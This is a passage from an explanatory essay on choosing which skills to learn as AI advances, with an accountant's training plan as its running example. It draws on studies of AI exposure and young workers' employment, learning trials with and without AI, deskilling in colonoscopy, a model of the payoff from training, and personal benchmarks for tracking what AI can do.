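| Complementary to AI, so that better AI makes it more useful | Directing AI agents | Making bespoke suits by hand |
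| In expandable demand | Taxi rides | Annual tax returns |
| Hard for others to learn | Specialist electrical work in data centres | Waiting at tables |

Only the first test depends directly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The second partly depends on one, because directing agents is valuable only while agents need direction. The other two concern customers and other workers, which no benchmark measures.

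The first test also goes out of date fastest. In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI could do programming tasks of about an hour. By February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for the best model. A learner who relies on an old list of what AI finds hard can choose badly even if the four tests are right.

Applying the four tests in 2016 would have led to better advice on radiology than Hinton's. Reading scans failed the first test if Hinton's view of AI was right, but the wider job did well on the other three. Coding would have done well on all four then but now fails the first. These are judgements in hindsight, though, and nobody has checked whether people who used the tests to choose their skills earned more.

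The fourth test conflicts with the need to recover the cost of training quickly. If a skill takes years to learn, other people can't acquire it quickly when pay rises, but the learner must rely on a longer-range forecast. The accountant's agent course does well on complementarity but badly on difficulty, because competitors can finish a similar course within weeks. The tax qualification is hard to obtain, but demand for it is less certain because many clients need only a fixed number of returns.

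### The record of exposure measures

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Many learners see it presented as a ranking of jobs at risk. Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, the best-known early attempt at this, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within two decades. It treated social and creative skills as obstacles to automation. But 80,000 Hours points out that therapy chatbots are now among the most popular uses of AI, and that by 2025 language models were already good at brainstorming and writing in many styles.

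Later measures started from what language models can do. The most influential, which Imas describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and others. It estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI, and that about 19 percent could have at least half affected.

Neither figure is a forecast of job losses. In the example of the reports, 60 percent of the analysts' work was exposed, and employment could fall from 25 to 10 or rise to 40. Gans and Goldfarb say that adding up exposed tasks will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. The measures also differ on which jobs are exposed. Webb's measure, which uses patents, has a correlation of only 0.31 with Felten and colleagues' measure, which uses AI benchmarks, so each accounts for about a tenth of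 the variation in the other.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most recent comparison with actual employment. It uses American payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent. It rose by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, as ranked by the measure from *GPTs are GPTs*. For the workforce as a whole, exposure has so far made little difference to employment.

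Exposure made much more difference to workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed fifth of occupations, but it also rose in about 30 percent of the most exposed fifth, so exposure is only a partial guide to a young person's odds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, and on each one young people's employment fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth.

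### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. This left their employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

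Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, so beginners are less likely to find a job in an occupation exposed to AI. Those who do find one earn about the same base pay as before.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task completely or work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users handed tasks over, but employment was flat or rising where they mostly worked with the AI, especially for experienced workers. This difference is the study's strongest evidence that AI is involved, because a general downturn in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

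Other economists have proposed different causes. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted education. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each factor.

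| Factor taken into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. The evidence on remote work is less clear. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found an effect of exposure.

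Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Graduates tend to work in exposed occupations, so a separate problem in the graduate job market would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points, or outside that range if the comparison has other flaws.

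The trend before ChatGPT is another reason for doubt. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points undid the pandemic gain, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019. A return to pre-pandemic levels can't explain that further fall, but a slower change that began before ChatGPT might.

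Between 2022 and 2024, the AI employment gap for young workers was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll records. The ADP customers in the study are larger than the average firm, and few have under ten employees, so the payroll data may miss young people who join small new companies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

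Unemployment figures are less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined American graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

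Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to find work as a junior programmer and becomes a shop manager counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't rise, but the years spent learning to program have lost some of their value. Fairlie and Wu also used a monthly household survey that includes few young people in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate change.

French data partly resemble the American payroll records. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as other firms. The similar pattern in two countries makes it less likely that the American result is an accident of ADP's customer list, though a worldwide change in office hiring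 could still explain both.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, and makes knowledge they gain through practice more valuable. In their data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on teachable knowledge, but that link disappears when they allow for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, and that link remains after the same adjustment.

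If this is right, tax exams could be worth more to an experienced accountant than to a new one. An accountant who has advised clients for ten years would add the qualification to practical knowledge that employers still seem to want. A 22-year-old who passes them would have mainly the written knowledge and would be applying for the junior jobs where hiring has fallen most.

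## Is it worth learning what AI can already do?

Trainee accountants first learn work that AI agents already do, such as matching payments to invoices, and firms are hiring fewer beginners to do it. Learning it could still be worthwhile, because someone has to notice when an agent gets it wrong. But the effort could be wasted if agents soon become so reliable that nobody needs to check their work.

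### The case for learning it

Shen and Tamkin (2026) argue in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that automation often moves people from doing a task to supervising it. Accounting software, for example, freed accountants from raw calculation, but they remained responsible for the result. To check a machine's work, they have to recognize mistakes, such as the audit agents' reliance on a client's own report of its receipts.

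People who can check AI's answers don't necessarily catch its mistakes. GIPA's *The evidence underneath*, an unsigned summary of research, describes a study in which Shaw and Nave gave nearly 1,400 people short reasoning puzzles. Consulting AI raised their accuracy by 25 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong.

People may also need basic skills before they can learn advanced ones. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a trial with law firms that draft patents for Google, in which some lawyers received an AI drafting tool and others worked as before. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that access to the tool improved the work senior lawyers later did without AI, but not the work junior lawyers did. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good.

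### The case against

Calculators and compilers are the usual counterexamples. Most office workers never do long division by hand, and few programmers read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code. Their work hasn't suffered, and they have had more time to learn other things.

People don't usually check a calculator's arithmetic because it is almost never wrong, though they still need enough number sense to notice that they typed an extra zero. The best audit agent, by contrast, got every check on a workpaper right in only 69 percent of attempts. It will be fair to compare AI to a calculator once such errors are rare, and forecasters can try to estimate when that will be.

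AI might also take over the checking. In mathematics, programs already verify proofs line by line, so nobody has to follow the whole argument to know that it is correct. Most office work has no such program, and the checker would be another fallible model. For example, people had rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted.

Shen and Tamkin accept part of the case against learning what AI can already do. They expect remembering exact code syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code-writing questions out of their test but kept questions about reading code, finding faults and understanding concepts. For a trainee accountant, the equivalent would be to learn how a reconciliation can go wrong without becoming fast at doing one by hand.

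### Trials of learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that it may be hard to learn to find faults without doing the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

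The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. The research comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

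A larger trial found similar harm among schoolchildren. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty math classes at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had one group practice with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a second with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. Compared with the group without AI, students with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse when they later worked alone. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice, and most of the later harm disappeared. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have had reason to think both chatbots were helping students learn.

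In other trials, AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and most of those used ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points, a gap that would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Cheating may explain about a fifth of the first gain, but nobody broke the rules in the second test.

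Students who were not allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. A learner's own impression is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is helping.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Many of these experiments tested tools designed for teaching. In one, an AI tutor built by researchers produced better results than active learning in a university physics class, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026).

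AI reduced learning among the programmers but increased it among the undergraduates, though both used GPT-4o for about half an hour. The instructions may explain much of the difference. The programmers earned a flat fee and had to finish as fast as they could, while the undergraduates had to learn the topic and earned more if they did well. AI also didn't shorten the undergraduates' study time, which averaged about 33 minutes with or without it. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside a laboratory, many students probably use AI to finish sooner. A trainee in a busy office is in a similar position to the programmers.

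### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted those with AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
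| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI. Those who handed everything over to it finished two and a half minutes faster than the concept group but scored 26 points lower. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored well whatever they did.

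The undergraduates' results have the same weakness but support the same conclusion. Only about six students had ChatGPT write for them. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing on their own, they scored slightly below that group. Students who used AI mainly for explanations gained less but kept most of that gain on the tests.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them, steering people toward working with the AI raised their later test scores. Methods that worked included a chatbot that withheld answers, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam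 results, perhaps because they could still easily get answers from it.

The timing of AI's help may matter too. In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a memo and completed other legal tasks. Those who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that AI had helped these students understand the governing law. Using AI to revise a finished draft tended to improve weak drafts and make the best ones worse, TaxProf Blog reports.

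### Losing a skill through disuse

The programmers who handed over their work never acquired the skill. Experienced people who stop using a skill risk becoming worse at it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days to mark suspected growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

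The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for several of the differences. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

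A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
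|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The changes among experienced doctors were small enough to be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, their detection rate without it afterward was about the same as before. But some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain in skill.

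Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may fade after people stop using AI, and mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A change in attention would also explain how people with decades of practice could get worse within three months. But even a temporary loss matters, because employers need good human checkers while AI is in daily use.

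*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence of danger to beginners is stronger because it comes from randomised trials. An experienced accountant who hands reconciliations to an agent may get rusty but has a skill to recover, while a trainee who has always handed them over never learned it.

### From short trials to long careers

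Expertise takes years to build, and none of the learning trials described here followed people for nearly that long. The programmers took their quiz straight after the task, and the undergraduates took their last test a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general difficulty that trials measure learning in only a few people, while records of AI use cover many people without measuring what they learn.

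A small loss in learning can grow into a large one, depending on how much each stage relies on the last. The programmers with AI scored about three-quarters as high as those without. Suppose a trainee learns only three-quarters of what they should at each of four stages. If each stage depends fully on the one before, the trainee ends up with about 32 percent of the intended skill (0.75⁴). If the stages are independent, the loss stays at a quarter, and the trainee can fill the gaps when a job requires it. Nobody has run a trial long enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

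*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines several years of practice records from competitive programmers and finds that newer entrants practise differently, in a way consistent with using AI. The records cannot establish that AI caused the change.

The AI in these trials is also out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people no longer have to think about what to ask, but newer models might give better explanations. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no reliable difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or between shorter and longer periods of use. However, the newer version was GPT-4, which could not do a trainee's whole job.

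### How long people will need to check AI's work

A human check is worth paying for as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing an audit workpaper costs £50 and an undetected error costs £5,000. An expert who catches 80 percent of errors is worth the fee if more than 1.25 percent of workpapers contain an error (0.0125 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £50). For a reviewer who catches only 20 percent, the error rate must be above 5 percent. Deeper knowledge therefore keeps its value longer as AI improves and makes fewer errors.

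The table starts from the best audit agent's current error rate of about 31 percent and projects how the odds of an error-free workpaper would grow at three rates: the rate in the MIT study of written tasks, twice that rate, and the much faster rate on the Remote Labor Index.

| Rate of improvement | Errors fall to 5% | Errors fall to 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Early 2032 | Autumn 2035 |
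| Twice the MIT rate | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Remote Labor Index | August 2027 | Early 2028 |

Someone who begins three years of audit training in January 2027 will finish in January 2030. At the slowest rate, an expert's checks stay worthwhile for more than five years after that, and at the middle rate for a little over one. At the fastest rate, they stop being worthwhile two years before the training ends. If an AI checker caught half of the agent's errors and the expert still caught 80 percent of the rest, the dates in the last column would be about 21 months earlier at the slowest rate and three months earlier at the fastest.

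The earliest dates are probably too soon. They depend on an agent improving from 69 to almost 99 percent as smoothly as other agents improved from 2.5 to 41 percent, but reliability has tended to improve more slowly than accuracy, and scores on some benchmarks have stalled well below the maximum. Regulators and insurers may also insist on a human check after it costs more than it saves, as they have in radiology.

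Tax work should need human checkers for longer, because the best model met the standard in only 10.8 percent of its attempts at the tax assignments. At the fastest rate, failures would fall to 1.25 percent in about January 2029, just as the accountant finishes the tax exams. At the middle rate, they would reach that level in late 2034. The need for checking is therefore a good reason to spend a few months learning the basics of work that AI already does, but a much weaker reason to spend three years on them, unless the training also leads to work that AI does badly.

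## How can one person plan learning under this uncertainty?

The accountant must register by the end of December to sit a tax exam in May, and no forecast can establish by then how much checking AI agents' work will need in 2028. Meanwhile, the accountant can work out how quickly each skill would have to lose its value for learning it to be a mistake, and avoid paying for all of a long course upfront.

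### A model of what training returns

Suppose a skill takes L months to learn and then brings in an extra b a month. Each month there is a probability s that it keeps its value, and value once lost does not return. The skill survives the training with probability s^L, the month after that with probability s^(L+1), and so on. Adding up the expected payments gives:

expected return = b × s^L / (1 − s)

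The learner then subtracts the cost of the training. The table gives returns as multiples of the monthly gain, b.

| Chance of keeping its value each month (s) | One month of training | Twelve months | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9b | 2.8b | 0.06b |
| 0.99 | 99b | 89b | 62b |

A skill with an s of 0.9, meaning a 90 percent chance of lasting each month, has a 28 percent chance of lasting a year, so a twelve-month course in it would probably be wasted. To match a one-month course, the longer course would have to teach a skill that brings in 3.2 times as much each month. At an s of 0.99, the chance of lasting a year is 89 percent, and the skill from the longer course would need to bring in only 12 percent more.

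These values of s are examples, and the learner needs a forecast to estimate the real one. If a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that a skill will lose its value within a year, s is the twelfth root of 0.5, or about 0.94. The learner needs a more precise forecast for long training than for short training. When s falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the return on a one-month course halves, but the return on a four-year course drops by about 70 percent.

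The probability that AI learns to do a task is only a starting point for estimating s, because a skill can keep its value after that happens, as radiologists' training did after AI could read many scans. The four tests of a skill's value also cover customers and competitors. The model leaves out retirement and interest, and treats a gradual loss of value as sudden. It also keeps s constant, although a skill may be safe for two years and then at great risk.

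Even so, a learner can use the model to work out how likely a skill must be to last for learning it to break even. With the invented figures used earlier, the agent course (two months, a £4,000 cost and gains of £400 a month) breaks even if s is about 0.92, which means the skill has a 35 percent chance of lasting through any given year. The tax qualification (24 months, £24,000 and £800 a month) needs an s of about 0.98, or a 78 percent chance each year. The accountant can therefore be quite pessimistic about the agent course and still take it, but needs some confidence that the qualification will last.

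### Stages, and evidence that would change the plan

A learner can reduce the risk by dividing a long course into parts that are useful on their own. Suppose a twelve-month course has four three-month stages, each of which adds a quarter of the monthly gain when it ends. At an s of 0.9, the expected return rises from 2.8b to 4.8b, because the learner benefits from the early stages while completing the later ones. At 0.99, it rises from 89b to 93b. Dividing the course therefore raises the return by a larger proportion when skills lose their value quickly.

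Many qualifications pay little until the last exam. Stages still help there, because the learner can stop before paying for the rest. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay on career planning, recommends shorter routes to credentials for this reason, along with light commitments and ordinary savings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people.)

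The essay also proposes that any preparation for AI should be worth doing even if nothing dramatic happens for fifteen years. This protects a learner if AI improves more slowly than forecast, but not if it improves faster, since an eight-year degree could easily meet this condition. A learner can also require that, if AI learns the work within two years, the training will still have been worth the time and money or can be abandoned with little loss. For the accountant, learning how bank reconciliations go wrong meets both conditions. It takes weeks, helps in checking agents now, and would still help if agents stopped improving.

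Learners should also write down, before they start, what evidence would make them stop. Someone who has spent a year on a course can easily explain away a new model's results. The essay gives examples of results over the next 18 to 24 months that would change its AGI forecast. It would expect AGI sooner if a model completed a multi-week software project in unfamiliar code with people correcting fewer than 5 percent of the steps, and later if agents at several companies made no progress on real work for a year. Learners need narrower criteria tied to the work they are training for, including evidence that would justify continuing.

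### What the advisers disagree about

The commentator Nate B. Jones thinks the best skill to learn is working with agents as their abilities change, which he calls "frontier operations". In *20 People. $100M Revenue. The 5 Operations Behind Every Tiny Team*, Jones (2026) divides it into five parts: knowing what agents can do in your own field, arranging work so that someone can check it as it passes between person and agent, keeping track of how agents fail, deciding which output deserves your attention, and forecasting what agents will be able to do in 6 to 12 months. For example, a programmer who noticed in early 2025 that coding agents were working alone for longer could have started practising reviewing code and writing specifications.

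Jones pictures the work that agents do reliably as the air inside a bubble, with people working at the surface. The surface grows with the bubble, so Jones concludes in Nate's Newsletter that each advance creates more decisions for people. But when a bubble's radius doubles, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each unit of AI work needs half as much human work. The surface also keeps growing only if there is always more work outside the bubble. Jones credits the skill for the high revenue per employee at AI companies such as Cursor and Lovable, but those companies also sell popular products in a fast-growing market.

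According to Jones, this skill goes out of date about every three months. If so, s is about 0.67, and the accountant's two-month course would return only £533 on its £4,000. Jones recommends practice over courses, which avoids this problem. Someone who hands ten real tasks a day to agents and evaluates the results gets 100 rounds of practice in ten working days. He also suggests recording every time an agent does unexpectedly well or badly.

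80,000 Hours agrees that people should learn to use AI on real problems, in their present job or at a growing company that applies AI. It also recommends management, communication, getting things done in government and skilled physical work, and advises against long training periods and routine office jobs. In the payback model, however, the length of training matters much less if the skill is well protected. Eight years of medical school return 38b at an s of 0.99 but about 410b at 0.998. 80,000 Hours lists legal liability and professional licensing among the reasons that people may stay in a job that AI can do, so s might be higher for medicine than for most office work.

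*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* argues for learning durable human skills. It predicts that these skills will stay valuable longest where nobody can easily check an answer or write down all the context, as in office politics, unclear problems and decisions with missing information. It advises people to define their job by the problem they solve, such as managing risk in complex deals, rather than by a method, such as writing contracts. It also advises beginners to do the work themselves, then compare it with the AI's version and study the difference, and people in mid-career to keep doing the hardest fifth of their work themselves.

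That advice seems to conflict with Jones's ten handovers a day, but the learning trials suggest handing work over is riskier for beginners than for people who already have the skill.

Dickens, who writes Philosophical Multicore, doubts that anyone can identify durable skills. He is pessimistic about any plan lasting several years in which AI does what it is good at today and people do the rest, because AI will probably have learned some of the rest by the time the plan matures. For example, 80,000 Hours pointed out that in 2025 AI still played Pokémon worse than most ten-year-olds because it was bad at open-ended tasks that unfold over days. In June 2026, Claude Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours.

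Dickens also questions the common advice to learn a trade, and would not be surprised if robot electricians outperformed the best human ones by 2029. Electricians might still keep their jobs for years after that. 80,000 Hours estimates that automating all physical work would take about a billion robots, and factories currently make only millions. Dickens's warning is about what robots will be able to do, so an apprentice electrician also needs a forecast of how many there will be and what they will cost.

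Dickens says the order in which AI gains new skills is hard to predict, and he doesn't list what to learn. His warning is most useful as a check on the other advice. For instance, a learner who relies on AI's weakness at judgement should retest that weakness every few months. Regular practice with current AI on real work passes this check, and it appears in both long lists of recommended skills and in Jones's five parts. It takes little effort, helps almost immediately and lets the learner see when AI has overcome a weakness.

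### A personal test set

One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* points out that published benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming much better than business advice or writing. It recommends that people "interview" AI models on their own work. The media company Every (2026) is building a benchmark for each employee that tests models on parts of that person's job against the employee's own standard. Every turns the corrections that people already give AI into checks for scoring the next model.

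Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good template for such a test. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that AI could not yet do but probably would be able to do by 31 December, and five harder ones that it probably still would not. She was about 80 percent confident in each forecast. In August she scored them on the same blog in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | Probably possible by December | By August | Probably still impossible in December | By August |
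|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A very good ten-hour text game | Not done |
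| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a leading journal | Arguably done |

If her confidence was right, AI should do about four tasks in the easier column and one in the harder column by the end of the year. By August the counts were about three and one, close to what she expected, although she judged AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Some answers have changed since then. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling with Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty.

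Several features of the lists are worth copying. Each entry names a finished product, and most say how much help the AI gets, such as a one-paragraph request. Where money matters, Cotra gives the AI a budget of about what a person would cost. The harder column can still show progress after AI has mastered the easier one.

When she scored her set, she also found some weak entries. AI had proved new theorems by August, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal, so the mathematics entry should have been two questions. The two video tasks were too similar in difficulty. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. A personal set should therefore include some of the vague requests that real clients and managers make.

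In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own job, then forecast when AI would do them well enough for him to use the result (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

| Ho's task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs a complex economic model | It worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
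| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but expects AI to manage the website first. People who guess what AI can do from what they find difficult will often be wrong about which tasks it will manage first.

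His forecast for the third task shows how to use a published trend without trusting it completely. Moving an article takes him about two hours. METR's time horizon was then about five hours for software, but horizons for work that involves looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about three to seven and a half minutes. Reaching two hours would take four to five doublings. At two doublings a year, that gives a date of around 2028, in line with his answer. At METR's more recent doubling time of 4.3 months, the date falls between mid-2027 and early 2028. A learner who keeps the calculation can change one number and get a new date within minutes.

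Epoch AI's 11-task test grew out of Ho's, and Epoch AI reran it when new models appeared. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's general index. That fits the low chances Ho gave for 2026, while someone who had looked only at the index would probably have expected better results.

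The person scoring the test needs to know the work well. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A novice may score a flawed answer as a pass. One remedy is to build the test from old work whose flaws and consequences are already known.

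### Measuring instead of guessing

People also misjudge what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, followed 16 programmers as they completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which was usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

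The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, as economists predicted a 39 percent saving and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. These programmers knew their projects unusually well and worked to high standards, and fewer than half had used that code editor before. The 95 percent interval for the slowdown was also wide, from 2 to 39 percent. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent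 more.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, although METR warns that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

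Intuition can give some idea of where AI will help, even though programmers in the first trial were badly wrong about how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and found a time saving of 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

Learners can run a small version of METR's trial on their own work. They list similar tasks, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and record the total time, including time spent checking and correcting the AI's output. A few dozen tasks will reveal only a large effect, since even METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. But learners would be able to detect an error as large as that of METR's programmers, who thought AI was saving them a fifth of their time when it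 was adding a fifth.

### The accountant's plan

In December 2026, the accountant starts with a test set of six finished jobs: two audit workpapers, a bank reconciliation with a known mistake, a client letter, a simple tax return and a succession plan for a family business. The employer has approved the AI system, and the accountant removes clients' names. Each job has a short list of what a usable answer must contain. Following Cotra's pattern, the accountant expects that by the end of 2027 agents will be able to do the first five jobs but will fail at the succession plan.

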